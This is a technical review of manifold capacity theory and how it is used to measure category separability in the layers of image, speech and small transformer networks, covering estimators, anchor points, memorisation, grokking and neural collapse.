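For manifolds of any shape, the 2017 theory calculates how much a weight vector w must change to accommodate one more manifold. If the manifold spans D directions around its centre, these and the direction of the centre give D + 1 axes. Only the projections of w on these axes, multiplied by the label, affect how the hyperplane classifies the manifold. These D + 1 numbers form a vector V. The manifold has the required margin κ if V·S ≥ κ for each of its points S, written in the same axes. At zero margin, the vectors V that satisfy this condition form a convex cone, because any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions.

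Now suppose that a weight vector already separates all the other manifolds. Because the new manifold has a random orientation, the projections of this weight vector on the new axes are independent standard Gaussian variables. Call them T. If T lies in the cone, the hyperplane already classifies the new manifold correctly. Otherwise the weights have to change enough to move T to the nearest point V of the cone. The capacity formula averages the square of this distance over all T:

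1/α = ⟨ min ‖V − T‖² ⟩, where V must satisfy V·S ≥ κ for every S

When the manifold is a single point at unit distance from the origin, there is only one axis, so V is a single number that must be at least κ. The distance is then the shortfall in Gardner's formula, so her result is the special case D = 0.

Line segments show how the average works in two dimensions. The endpoints are (1, R) and (1, −R), so at zero margin the cone is a wedge in the plane with an opening angle of π − 2 arctan R. T is equally likely to point in any direction, which leaves three possibilities:

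- T lies inside the wedge. The distance is zero, and the segment lies strictly on the correct side.
- T lies within a right angle of the wedge on either side. The nearest point is on the wedge's edge, and the squared distance averages 1. One endpoint then touches the boundary.
- T lies in the remaining sector, which has an angle of 2 arctan R. The nearest point is the tip of the wedge, and the squared distance is the squared length of T, which averages 2. The whole segment then lies in the boundary.

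The two right angles contain half of all directions and contribute ½ to the average. The remaining sector contains a fraction (arctan R)/π of them and contributes twice that, so the sum is ½ + (2/π) arctan R, as before. The calculation also shows that half of all segments touch the boundary at one end, whatever their length, while the share that lie entirely within it grows from zero to one half as the segments get longer.

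The 2017 paper derived the general formula with the replica method, assuming replica symmetry. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, derived manifold capacity without replicas by calculating how the best weight vector responds when one manifold or one weight is added. They also found a derivation only a few lines long that treats the solution as independent of the data. That assumption is false, but a symmetry of the problem ensures that the resulting capacity is correct. These are physicists' derivations, not rigorous proofs.

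### Anchor points

When T lies outside the cone, the nearest V has the form

V = T + λS̃

where λ is a positive number and S̃ is a single point of the manifold's convex hull. This is the anchor point. Among all points of the hull, it has the smallest projection on V, so it lies exactly at the required margin. The hyperplane with the largest margin has a weight vector that is a weighted sum of the anchor points, one from each manifold, with their labels as signs. We could therefore replace every manifold by its anchor point and get the same hyperplane.

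An anchor point's position depends on the other manifolds as well as its own, because they determine the direction from which the boundary approaches. In a new random arrangement, the same ball will have its anchor point elsewhere on its surface. If the whole ball lies in the margin boundary, the anchor point is inside the ball. If a ball already has more than the required margin, its λ is zero and it has no influence on the hyperplane. Its anchor point is then, by convention, the point nearest the boundary.

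The convex hull of a cloud of sampled points has corners, edges and flat faces, so the margin boundary can touch it in more ways. The boundary can contain a whole edge or face, with the anchor point somewhere on it. An anchor point of a real category may therefore lie between the sampled activation vectors and not correspond to any actual input.

### Manifold radius and dimension

Chung and her co-authors use the distribution of anchor points to define a manifold's size and dimension. Let s be the offset of the anchor point from the manifold's centre, in units of the centre's distance from the origin, and let ŝ be the vector of length 1 in the same direction. Let t be the D components of T that do not belong to the centre. The manifold radius R_M and the manifold dimension D_M are then

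R_M² = ⟨‖s‖²⟩

D_M = ⟨(t·ŝ)²⟩

with both averages taken over the Gaussian vector T. The radius is the typical distance from the centre to the anchor point. The dimension measures how closely the anchor point can follow a random direction. On a small ball the anchor point always lies directly opposite t, so (t·ŝ)² equals the squared length of t, which averages D. For a line segment, ŝ can only point one way or the other along the line, and the average is 1. Other shapes fall in between, so D_M is never more than D.

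These two numbers are enough to predict capacity when D_M is about 5 or more:

α ≈ α₀((κ + R_M√D_M)/√(1 + R_M²))

A manifold of any shape is about as hard to separate as a ball with the same radius and dimension. Simulations of ellipsoids, polytopes and closed curves supported this. Chung and Abbott emphasise that manifolds with different geometry can therefore have the same capacity, because a smaller radius can offset a higher dimension. For example, a ball with radius 0.1 and dimension 100 requires the same extra margin as one with radius 0.2 and dimension 25.

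### Why ordinary variance is not enough

Researchers usually describe a cloud of points by its covariance matrix. The total variance measures the cloud's size, and the participation ratio measures how many directions carry most of the variance. For eigenvalues vᵢ, the participation ratio is (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ². Both measures depend on every point, whereas separability depends only on the convex hull. Adding a thousand points near the centre of a category reduces its variance but makes it no easier to separate.

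The two kinds of measure can differ widely, as they do for a polytope with corners at distance R in both directions along each of D axes. The corners vary equally along all the axes, so the participation ratio is D. But if the polytope is small, its anchor point is almost always a corner on the axis where t has its largest component. The manifold dimension is then about the square of the largest of D Gaussian components, which is only about 2 ln D. For D = 100, the participation ratio is 100 and the manifold dimension is about 9. The 2017 paper reports the same logarithmic growth for closed curves that bend through D dimensions as a single angle varies. Manifold dimension can therefore differ from both the number of variables that generate a manifold and the number of dimensions it spans.

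For small ellipsoids, the manifold dimension and the participation ratio agree. One example in the paper has 200 axes, 10 with radius r and 190 with radius 0.1r. Both measures are about 14 as long as r is below about 0.3. As r grows, the manifold dimension rises towards 200 while the participation ratio stays at about 14. This happens because a hyperplane can separate small ellipsoids without being parallel to their axes. When the ellipsoids are large, even the short axes are long enough to cross the boundary, so the weight vector has to be nearly orthogonal to every axis.

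Chung and her co-authors also built ellipsoids with realistic proportions, taking the radii from the activation vectors of one category of photographs in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The ellipsoid spans 1,023 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions, but when the ellipsoid is small, its manifold dimension is about 15. The theory strictly requires D to be much smaller than N, but its predictions still matched simulations because most of the radii are tiny.

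### What the theory assumes

The capacity formula holds in the limit where N and P are large, with P/N and D fixed. It assumes that the centres and directions of the manifolds are random and independent, and that each manifold gets its label by a fair coin toss. It also requires every point to be on the correct side of the hyperplane. If noise can move points in each category arbitrarily far, no hyperplane can satisfy this, and the theory would need to allow some errors. The formula also assumes the manifolds are fully known, so it does not predict how well a hyperplane fitted to a sample of each category would classify new members.

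Some of these conditions are easy to relax. If the manifolds have different shapes, 1/α for the mixture is the average of 1/α for the separate shapes, so the categories that are hardest to separate have the largest effect on capacity. If half the manifolds have a capacity of 2 and the other half 0.05, the mixture has a capacity of about 0.1.

Unequal labels raise capacity less for manifolds than for points. If a fraction f of the manifolds have the label +1, a small f raises capacity only while f(1 + R²) is well below 1, where R is the manifold's radius in the limit of small size. At f = 0.1, most of the benefit is gone by R = 3. For very large manifolds, capacity stays near 1/D however rare the label is, because the hyperplane must still be parallel to all of them.

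Independence is the most doubtful assumption for real networks. Photographs of dogs and of cats vary in many of the same ways, such as viewing angle and lighting, so their manifolds probably share directions. In the extreme case where all manifolds vary along the same D directions, w only has to be orthogonal to D directions instead of PD. With N = 1,000 and D = 10, the capacity for manifolds of unlimited extent rises from 95 to 1,980. Correlated centres can make separation harder, and the 2017 paper left both kinds of correlation to later work.

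### Two categories and concentration of measure

Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, showed that in high dimensions a hyperplane can usually separate any one point of a random sample from all the others. Their proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of random quantities in high dimensions to stay close to their averages. In 100 dimensions, their bound allows this separation for every point in a sample of up to 2.7 million. Cover's limit of 200 points still holds because it concerns typical dichotomies, and separating single points involves only 2.7 million dichotomies, a negligible share of the total.

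Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, applies the same approach to two whole categories. He assumes that the coordinates within each category are independent, that the two means differ, and that each category's total variance stays below a fixed limit in any number of dimensions. He uses this limit to express that a category is a low-dimensional manifold. If we project a category with total variance C onto a random direction in N dimensions, the projection's variance averages C/N, so the points fall in a narrower band as N grows. He concludes that the two bands separate in high enough dimensions if the projected means differ, a requirement he calls the non-singularity condition.

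However, the gap between the means also shrinks. When projected onto a random direction, the gap is typically the original distance divided by √N, and the width of the bands shrinks at the same rate. Zhang acknowledges that a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the means, and suggests using a direction close to that difference, with some randomness added. But the variance along that direction need not shrink.

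The theorem's conclusion can fail even when all his conditions hold. Let two categories have Gaussian first coordinates, with means of +1 and −1 and variance 1, and let every other coordinate be zero. On any direction that separates the means, a random member of one category falls on the correct side of a random member of the other 92% of the time, whether N is 10 or 10 million. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition. One sufficient condition is that the variance in every direction approaches zero as N grows while the distance between the means stays fixed. A category that varies mainly along a few directions does not meet that condition.

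Even if corrected, Zhang's result would address a narrower question than manifold capacity does. It bounds the error for a random pair of points from two categories but does not give the number of categories that a hyperplane can divide, and Zhang leaves the required number of dimensions to future work. For two categories with random orientations, the argument about unlimited manifolds gives a stronger result. Making the hyperplane's normal vector orthogonal to all their directions leaves N − 2D dimensions, in which each category is a single point, and two dimensions are enough to separate two points under any labelling. The categories are therefore separable whenever N is at least 2D + 2, regardless of their size. With D = 25 that takes 52 dimensions, far fewer than most layers have, so finding that one pair of categories is separable reveals little about the shape of either.

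## How is manifold capacity measured in a real network?

Almost any wide layer can separate a single pair of categories, so a useful measurement has to show how easily it does so. Researchers choose categories and inputs, record the activation vectors at one layer, and estimate manifold capacity from them. They then need to compare the estimate with the capacity of vectors without category structure.

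### Recording the activation vectors

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) ran 50 photographs from each of 50 categories through versions of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For speech networks, it used 50 words, each spoken by 50 people.

For a language model, researchers also have to choose which token's vector to measure. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained on tasks such as modular addition. They describe taking the last token's vector at the final layer, from which the model computes its answer.

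A manifold can also cover much less than a category. Dapello and colleagues treated 50 slightly altered copies of one photograph as a manifold, to see how far small changes in the input spread through the network. If the copies are identical and the network has no added randomness, all 50 vectors are the same and the manifold is a single point. The capacity should then be 2, so identical copies provide a simple test of a capacity estimator.

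Layers in image networks often have too many units to analyse directly, so researchers first project the activation vectors onto a smaller number of random directions. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, used 8,000 directions for ResNet50 layers with between 25,088 and 802,816 units. Dapello and colleagues used 5,000. A projection onto 5,000 random directions typically changes the distance between two points by about 1%, and it has little effect on capacity as long as the categories would remain separable in far fewer than 5,000 dimensions.

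### Simulated capacity

The most direct estimate comes from reducing the number of dimensions until separation fails. For P categories and a trial number of dimensions n, the simulation works as follows:

1. Project all the activation vectors onto n random directions.
2. Give each category a random label, +1 or −1.
3. Check whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the two groups.

Repeating these steps with new directions and labels gives p(n), the fraction of trials in which the categories are separable. This fraction rises from near 0 to 1 as n increases. The critical dimension N* is the smallest n for which p(n) is at least one half, and a binary search can find it. The capacity is α = P/N*. For example, if 50 categories have a critical dimension of 500, their capacity is 0.1.

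N* can also be defined as Σ(1 − p(n)), summed over n from 1 to the width of the layer. If p(n) jumps abruptly from 0 to 1, this sum counts the values of n at which separation fails. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the sum of p(n) instead. This is apparently a mistake, since it would give easily separated categories a low capacity.

Because the directions are random, the result depends on how many directions separate the categories, not only on the best one. *Two Speeds of Learning* illustrates this with two Gaussian clouds side by side in a plane, whose centres are each two horizontal standard deviations from the vertical line between them. The vertical line classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however tall the clouds are. If the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees, the best possible accuracy depends on the clouds' shape.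 It is almost 98% for clouds a tenth as tall as they are wide, 92% for round clouds and 58% for clouds ten times as tall as they are wide.

Simulation makes few assumptions, but it is slow because every trial requires a new search for a separating hyperplane. Wakhloo and colleagues could use it to check their results because they had few data points, but they consider it infeasible for larger sets.

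### The mean-field estimate

The estimator based on the 2018 theory replaces these trials with the average distance to a cone, calculated separately for each category. The axes come from the centre of the category's activation vectors and the directions in which they vary around it. The estimator averages the squared distance from many random Gaussian vectors to the cone to get 1/α for that category, then averages 1/α over all categories.

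The same calculation gives the anchor points, which determine the manifold radius R and dimension D. Dapello and colleagues combine R and D into a manifold width, R√D, which is the extra margin that the centres of small manifolds need.

Since the calculation treats each category separately, it cannot account for similarities between categories. In 2020 Uri Cohen and colleagues introduced a low-rank correction for correlated centres. They find a few directions that the centres share and remove them from the data before applying the 2018 formula. Wakhloo and colleagues call this the best approximation available at the time, but note that Cohen's group had already found that it fails on some network data.

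### Correlated centres and shared axes

Wakhloo and colleagues calculated the effect of correlations exactly for spheres in the limit of many categories. In their model, the centres of any two spheres have correlation ψ (psi), and their corresponding axes have correlation λ (lambda). At zero margin, capacity is the same as for uncorrelated spheres with radius

R′ = R √((1 − λ)/(1 − ψ))

Correlated axes therefore make the spheres easier to separate, and correlated centres make them harder. We can split each axis into a part that all the spheres share and a part of its own. Making w orthogonal to the shared parts uses up only D dimensions, as with manifolds that vary along the same D directions, and this is negligible when there are many spheres. The rest of each axis is √(1 − λ) times the original length. The shared part of the centres does not help separate the spheres, because about half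 the categories need a positive value of w·x and the other half need a negative one. The usable part of each centre is therefore √(1 − ψ) times the original length.

Uncorrelated spheres of dimension 25 and radius 0.1 have a capacity of 0.97. If their centres have a correlation of 0.75, the effective radius doubles to 0.2 and the capacity falls to 0.54. An equal correlation between the axes would cancel this effect. With fully correlated axes, the capacity at zero margin is 2, the same as for points. If all the centres coincide, no hyperplane can separate categories with opposite labels.

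They also derived a formula for manifolds of any shape and tested it on a ResNet50 trained on unlabelled photographs. The test used 45 photographs from each of 70 categories, at 13 of the network's 49 ReLU layers and its final pooling layer. The formula's estimates closely matched the simulated capacity, but the low-rank correction gave values that were much too high in the later layers, which are usually of most interest. Late-layer results from the low-rank correction therefore need checking against simulation or a method that includes all the correlations.

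### GLUE and the critical dimension

GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) is a method that Chi-Ning Chou and colleagues introduced in 2025. It calculates N* for the actual set of categories and does not assume that their positions are random.

Multiply each activation vector by its category's label, so that a hyperplane separates the categories if all these signed points lie on its positive side. The weighted sums of the signed points, with nonnegative weights, form a convex cone. Now draw a vector t whose N coordinates are independent standard Gaussian variables, and find the point of the cone nearest to it. This point is the projection of t onto the cone, and

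N* = ⟨‖projection of t onto the cone‖²⟩

where the average is over both t and the labels.

The mean squared length of t's projection onto a cone measures the cone's size as a number of dimensions. If the cone is a flat subspace of d dimensions, the projection has d Gaussian coordinates, and its squared length averages d. If the cone is a single ray, t points away from it half the time, which makes the projection zero, and the average is ½. For P points at right angles to each other, the average is P/2, which gives the perceptron capacity of 2.

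The weight vectors that separate the categories form a cone whose dimension, in this sense, is N − N*. In N-dimensional space, two subspaces must share a direction if their dimensions add up to more than N. High-dimensional cones in random orientations almost always follow the same rule. A random n-dimensional subspace therefore almost always contains a separating weight vector when n is clearly above N*, and almost never when n is clearly below it. This is why the formula agrees with the simulation. According to Chou, Le and colleagues, the difference between the two capacities shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

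As in the mean-field estimate, the squared length of the projection is the squared distance from a Gaussian vector to the nearest separating weight vector. Unlike that estimate, GLUE finds one weight vector for all categories together, so the calculation already includes their correlations. At zero margin, the numerical procedure of Wakhloo and colleagues solves the same problem, although they derived it for an infinite number of categories.

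*Two Speeds of Learning* uses 200 random vectors for each estimate. For 256 unrelated points, N* is about 128, and 200 draws give a standard error of just over 1, or about 1%. The choice of photographs or sentences can easily cause a larger error, so the study also repeats the calculation 50 times for each configuration.

### GLUE's measures of geometry

Each draw produces one anchor point per category. GLUE calls the average of a category's anchor points its anchor center, and the difference between an anchor point and this centre its axis part. From these, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, calculate an effective dimension D, an effective radius R and a quantity called effective utility, Ψ (psi), which together give the capacity:

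α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D

The formula is exact because of how the three quantities are defined. Without Ψ, it is the approximation for large balls, so Ψ corrects for smaller ones. For uncorrelated balls of dimension 25, Ψ is about 0.96 at radius 1 and about 0.52 at radius 0.2. It approaches zero as the balls shrink to points, because shrinking already tiny balls barely changes capacity.

*Two Speeds of Learning* defines center alignment as the average absolute cosine between the anchor centers of different categories, and axis alignment as the average absolute cosine between different categories' axis parts within the same draw. The other two papers use inner products without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so their values also depend on the scale of the activation vectors. The 2025 paper adds center–axis alignment, the average absolute inner product between one category's anchor center and another's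 axis part.

Published descriptions disagree about how axis alignment affects capacity. *Two Speeds of Learning* associates higher alignment with lower capacity, while *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* explains that shared directions of variation reduce the effective dimension and make separation easier. The formula for spheres supports the second view, as does the example of two categories that each extend without limit in 25 directions. N* is 51 if their directions are separate (50 for the directions and one for the two centres), but only 26 if they share all 25. A rise in axis alignment therefore does not by itself show that categories have become harder to separate.

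### Capacity without category structure

A positive capacity does not show that a network has organised its categories. Suppose that each category is an arbitrary set of M unrelated points. P categories then contain PM points, and by Cover's result a hyperplane can separate half of their dichotomies in PM/2 dimensions. The capacity is therefore

α = P/(PM/2) = 2/M

With 50 points per category, this is 2/50 = 0.04. A single balanced labelling of 256 points gives two categories of 128 points each. N* is then about 128, and the capacity is 2/128, or about 0.016.

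For unrelated points, every labelling is equally likely to be separable, so giving all points in a category the same label doesn't change the chance of separating them. For real activation vectors, we can get almost the same baseline by shuffling the points among the categories and repeating the measurement.

The baseline differs between studies because they use different numbers of points:

| Study | Categories in each dichotomy | Points per category | Unstructured capacity |
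|---|---|---|---|
| Dapello and colleagues | 50 | 50 | 0.040 |
| Wakhloo and colleagues | 70 | 45 | 0.044 |
| Chou and colleagues, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* | 2 | 50 | 0.040 |
| Chou and colleagues, *Two Speeds of Learning* | 2 | 30 | 0.067 |

A capacity of 0.05 would be above the baseline with 50 points per category and below it with 30. Adding points to a category can enlarge its convex hull but never shrink it, so its capacity falls or stays the same. We can compare two networks only if both measurements use the same number of points per category.

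Capacity can also be lower than the baseline. If every point in one category has a near-duplicate in another, the boundary has to pass between the two points in each pair. Separating two such categories of 50 points each takes about 75 dimensions instead of 50, so the capacity is about 0.027. A value this low would suggest that the layer represents something other than the chosen categories.

Narrow layers limit how many points can be used. Without category structure, 2,500 points need about 1,250 dimensions, so a layer with 768 units could not separate them. *Two Speeds of Learning* samples only 30 points from each category to make sure the categories are separable before any projection. When the data do not span enough dimensions, Wakhloo and colleagues add 0.001 to the diagonal of the correlation matrix, which in effect gives every axis a small extra dimension of its own. This makes the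 calculation stable but can also produce a finite capacity for categories that no hyperplane separates.

### Other choices that change the result

The choice of which dichotomies to average over can affect the measured capacity more than the choice of estimator. The usual options are random labels for all categories, one category against the rest, or one pair at a time. Suppose that 50 categories extend without limit along the same 10 directions. With random labels for all 50, N* is 10 + 25 = 35, and the capacity is 50/35, or about 1.4. For pairs, N* is 10 + 1 = 11, and the capacity is 2/11, or about 0.18. The activation vectors are the same in both cases, but the 10 dimensions needed to avoid the shared directions are spread over 50 categories in the first case and only two in the second. If every category had its own 10 directions, both calculations would give about 0.095.

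Centring matters because the hyperplanes pass through the origin. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activation vectors after a ReLU all share a positive component. Suppose two categories have opposite labels and each is so tight that it is almost a point. If their centres are perpendicular, N* is 1 and the capacity is 2. Adding a large common vector to both makes the signed centres nearly opposite and lowers the capacity to about 1.3. Subtracting the mean of the pair makes the signed centres coincide and raises the capacity to 4, so the limit of 2 does not apply to centred pairs. After centring, no hyperplane through the origin can put both categories on the same side, so the calculation must exclude dichotomies that give them the same label.

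A large component shared by all the centres can instead make the mean-field estimate too high, because it lengthens the centres and makes each manifold's relative radius look smaller. If the shared component accounts for three quarters of each centre's squared length, the uncorrected estimate for the earlier spheres is 0.97 instead of 0.54.

Differences in width also complicate comparisons between layers. N* does not depend directly on the number of units, and adding units that always output zero leaves it unchanged. But at the same capacity, a wider layer can separate more categories. At α = 0.1, a layer with 1,000 units could separate about 100 categories, and one with 4,000 units about 400, assuming the additional categories had the same geometry as the measured ones. Alignment values depend on width more directly. The average absolute cosine between two random vectors is about 0.08 in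 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 5,000, so a small difference in center alignment between two layers may reflect only their widths.

Some measurements replace the theory's radius and dimension with simpler quantities, such as the average distance from the centre and the participation ratio. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures* calls the participation ratio "task-agnostic" because it does not depend on how the categories have to be separated. It is also limited by the sample size, so 50 points cannot give a value above 49. The choice of measure can change the predicted capacity severalfold. For the polytope with corners along 100 axes and a radius of 0.2, the capacity formula gives 0.21 with the participation ratio and 0.86 with the manifold dimension.

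Even papers that follow the theory can define manifold radius differently. The approximate formula in the 2025 paper has no square root, so a ball with a radius of 0.2 by the other papers' definition would have a radius of 0.04 by this one.

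## Do vision and speech networks learn to separate their categories?

Training makes the categories of image and speech networks easier to separate in late layers than in the raw input. Two studies first showed this with manifold capacity. Cohen, Chung and colleagues measured capacity layer by layer in image classifiers (*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, 2020), and Stephenson, Feather and colleagues did the same for speech recognisers (*Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, 2020). Both studies used the mean-field estimate with the low-rank correction for correlated centres, and compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same design.

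### Image classifiers

Cohen and colleagues studied AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They took 50 categories at a time and built two manifolds for each category, one from all of its roughly 1,000 photographs and the other from only the 10% that scored highest for that category. As a control, they shuffled the photographs among the categories, which gives a capacity of about 0.02 when each category has 100 photographs.

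In the pixels, the real categories were no easier to separate than the shuffled ones. Capacity rose through the layers of the trained networks, mostly near the end, to about ten times the shuffled value. It hardly rose in an untrained AlexNet. VGG-16, which classifies photographs more accurately than AlexNet, also reached a higher capacity.

In AlexNet, manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and manifold radius fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. The exact formula for balls can be used to calculate how much each change contributes to separability.

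| Manifold dimension | Manifold radius | Capacity of equivalent balls |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.4 | 0.019 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.074 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The fall in dimension alone nearly quadruples capacity, compared with an increase of about two thirds from the fall in radius alone. Cohen and colleagues made the same comparison at each layer. When they kept the radius at its pixel value and changed only the dimension, balls reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Changing only the radius had little effect.

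Centre correlation also fell through the layers of the trained AlexNet but stayed high in the untrained one. To test whether this affects capacity, Cohen and colleagues moved the centres to random positions without changing the manifolds' shapes. Capacity rose, especially in the first layers, where the centres are most correlated. Lower centre correlation therefore explains part of the rise in capacity through the trained network. The directions in which different categories vary also became less aligned through the layers, but this had little effect on capacity.

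These estimates depend on the low-rank correction, which can give values that are much too high in late layers. However, Cohen and colleagues checked the estimates for AlexNet and VGG-16 against simulated capacity and found good agreement.

They also built manifolds by shifting or shearing a single photograph. For the largest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the last layer. The dimension of the shifted-photograph manifolds dropped sharply at the first convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The network needed many more layers to reduce the differences between photographs of the same category, and the dimension of those category manifolds rose in the middle of the network before it fell.

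The improvement comes from several operations combined. ReLU units usually reduce radius and centre correlation but raise dimension. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, reduces radius and dimension but usually raises centre correlation. In trained networks, a block of convolution, ReLU and pooling tends to reduce all three measures. With random weights, the opposing effects produce almost no net gain.

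### Speech recognisers

Stephenson and colleagues trained a convolutional network to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording, from a vocabulary of 793 words. They trained a second copy to identify which of 433 people was speaking. They also trained Deep Speech 2, a network that transcribes speech one character at a time, on 960 hours of recordings. Each word manifold came from recordings of different people saying the same word, and each speaker manifold came from recordings of one person saying different words.

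| Categories | Network | Change in capacity | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Convolutional, trained on words | Rises, most in the last layer | Radius, dimension and centre correlation fall |
| Words | Deep Speech 2 | Rises modestly | Radius, dimension and centre correlation fall |
| Words | Convolutional, trained on speakers | No rise from training | |
| Speakers | Convolutional, trained on words | Falls below the untrained network | Dimension rises, radius stays the same |
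| Speakers | Deep Speech 2 | Falls in the later, recurrent layers | Dimension rises, radius stays the same |
| Speakers | Convolutional, trained on speakers | Rises in later layers | |

The two convolutional networks have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from the training task. In the networks trained to recognise speech, the speakers' centres also became less correlated, which should make speakers easier to separate, but the rise in dimension outweighed this effect.

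Deep Speech 2 received no word labels in training, yet its word manifolds became easier to separate. When Stephenson and colleagues used activations from the whole recording, capacity reached only 1.4 times the value for unrelated points, or about 0.14 with 20 recordings per word. The recurrent layers process a recording one time step after another, and at the best step capacity was 3.6 times the value for unrelated points. At steps far from the word, it was no higher than that value.

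Characters, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and parts of speech also became easier to separate in Deep Speech 2, but words improved most in the final layers. Each word manifold had 20 examples, while each of the others had 50. This difference is unlikely to explain why words did better, because dividing a manifold's capacity by the capacity of unrelated points tends to favour larger samples.

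### Memorising false labels

Most of the change in the speech networks happened early in training. Each word's manifold dimension fell while the participation ratio of all the words together rose, so the words spread out in different directions as each one became more compact.

These results do not show whether the network has learned features that apply to new examples or has only memorised the training set. To distinguish the two, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues gave some training images false labels (*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). In their main example, they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, after randomly permuting half the labels. They then measured capacity for the mislabelled images, once grouped by true label and once by false label.

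When test accuracy peaked during training, grouping the mislabelled images by their false labels gave every layer a capacity close to 0.04, the value for groups of 50 unrelated points. Grouping them by their true labels gave a capacity that rose with depth, even though the network had never received those labels. The features it had learned from correctly labelled images also applied to the mislabelled ones.

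By the end of training, the network had memorised the false labels. Capacity for the groups defined by the false labels rose abruptly in the last layers because the groups' radius and dimension fell. In the same layers, the true categories became harder to separate again, while the early layers hardly changed. Resetting only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training restored more than 90% of the best test accuracy.

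Memorisation starts late because the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, is initially small for randomly labelled images. At the start of training, the network gives every category about the same probability. The gradient for one category's readout weights is then proportional to the difference between the average activation vector of the images with that label and the average over all images. Correctly labelled images of cats share features, so the difference is substantial. Images that share a random label are a random sample, so their average is close to the overall one. For 250 such images, the difference is typically about one sixteenth of a single image's distance from the overall average.

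This argument explains the timing but not why memorisation is concentrated in the last layers. The 2021 study ruled out one explanation, that gradients become too small in the early layers, and left the abrupt change with depth as an open question.

The same study trained versions of ResNet-18 with different widths on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. As width increased, test accuracy fell and then rose again, a pattern known as double descent. At the end of training, the manifold dimension of the test images rose and fell over the same range of widths, while radius and centre correlation changed steadily.

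### Lazy and rich learning

A network can also improve its accuracy mostly by adjusting its readout, while its internal features hardly change. Researchers call this lazy learning, as opposed to rich learning, in which the features adapt to the task. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou and colleagues scaled the network's output to control how fast the inner layers learn relative to the readout. They trained two-layer networks on artificial data and deeper networks, including VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on images.

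Test accuracy improved under both lazy and rich training, so it could not distinguish them. Chou and colleagues report that the increase in capacity at the last layer tracked the scale factor better than conventional measures did. They also used the manifold geometry to identify distinct stages within a training run, and found that networks with different scale factors untangled their categories in different ways. Two networks that both count as rich learners can therefore change their category manifolds differently.

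In 2023 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues also used the lazy–rich distinction to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but stays near chance on test examples until much later, when test accuracy suddenly rises. They proposed that this rise happens when the network switches from lazy to rich learning. If the features stay fixed until then, the critical dimension N* should stay flat and drop only when test accuracy starts to rise.

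Chou and colleagues tested this prediction in *Two Speeds of Learning*, using transformers and simpler feedforward networks. The tasks were addition modulo 113, combining two permutations of five items, and computing the parity of three unknown bits out of 40. On training examples, between about 20% and 80% of the total fall in N* came before test accuracy started to rise. On test examples, the share was between 5% and 50%. Features clearly improve early in some cases, but a share of 5% is hard to distinguish from Kumar's prediction.

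The other part of their explanation concerns the readout, whose weight updates depend on how similar the activation vectors of different examples are. Before test accuracy rose, these similarities matched the labels much better for training examples than for test examples, so the updates favoured the training set. This gap closed as test accuracy improved, and it was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking. On this account, the readout fits the training examples quickly while the features improve slowly, and test accuracy jumps when the features are good enough.

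Radius and dimension fell in both kinds of network. In the feedforward networks, the centres became more aligned and the axes less aligned, while the opposite happened in the transformers. By the formula for correlated spheres, both alignment changes in the feedforward networks make separation harder, so the reductions in radius and dimension must have outweighed them.

Not every delayed rise in test accuracy has this cause. An earlier study reported grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after enlarging the initial weights more than fourfold and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that N* rose in this network before test accuracy did, and that new linear probes trained on its activation vectors became less accurate, so the features were getting worse. The delay disappeared with standard initial weights and the full training set.

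They found a similar decline in a network trained with false labels, whose test accuracy fell and then recovered during training. N* rose while accuracy was falling, which fits the 2021 finding that true categories become harder to separate as a network memorises false labels.

### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a classifier labels every training example correctly. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described the state that the final activation vectors then approach and called it neural collapse. The vectors in each category converge on their own point, so all the training images of dogs end up with nearly the same activation vector. The category centres become equally far from their overall mean and from one another. They form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three categories and a regular tetrahedron for four.

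When the centres of P categories form a simplex, the cosine between any two of them is −1/(P − 1). No arrangement of P vectors can make all the cosines lower, because the squared length of the sum of P unit vectors is P plus P(P − 1) times their average pairwise cosine, and a squared length cannot be negative.

Neural collapse shrinks each category to a point, which raises capacity to 2, the maximum for random labels and many categories. Arranging the P centres as a simplex doesn't raise capacity further at zero margin. The centres remain in general position when projected onto fewer than P − 1 random dimensions, so Cover's count gives the same result as for random points. The equal spacing matters when the boundary needs a margin, because it keeps the closest pair of centres as far apart as possible.

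AlexNet's last feature layer is far from this limit. Its capacity is about 0.12 by the ball formula, and its manifold radius is 0.8, so the points within each category are still considerably spread out.

A common measure of collapse, NC1, compares the covariance within categories, Σ_W, with the covariance of their centres, Σ_B:

NC1 = (1/P) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

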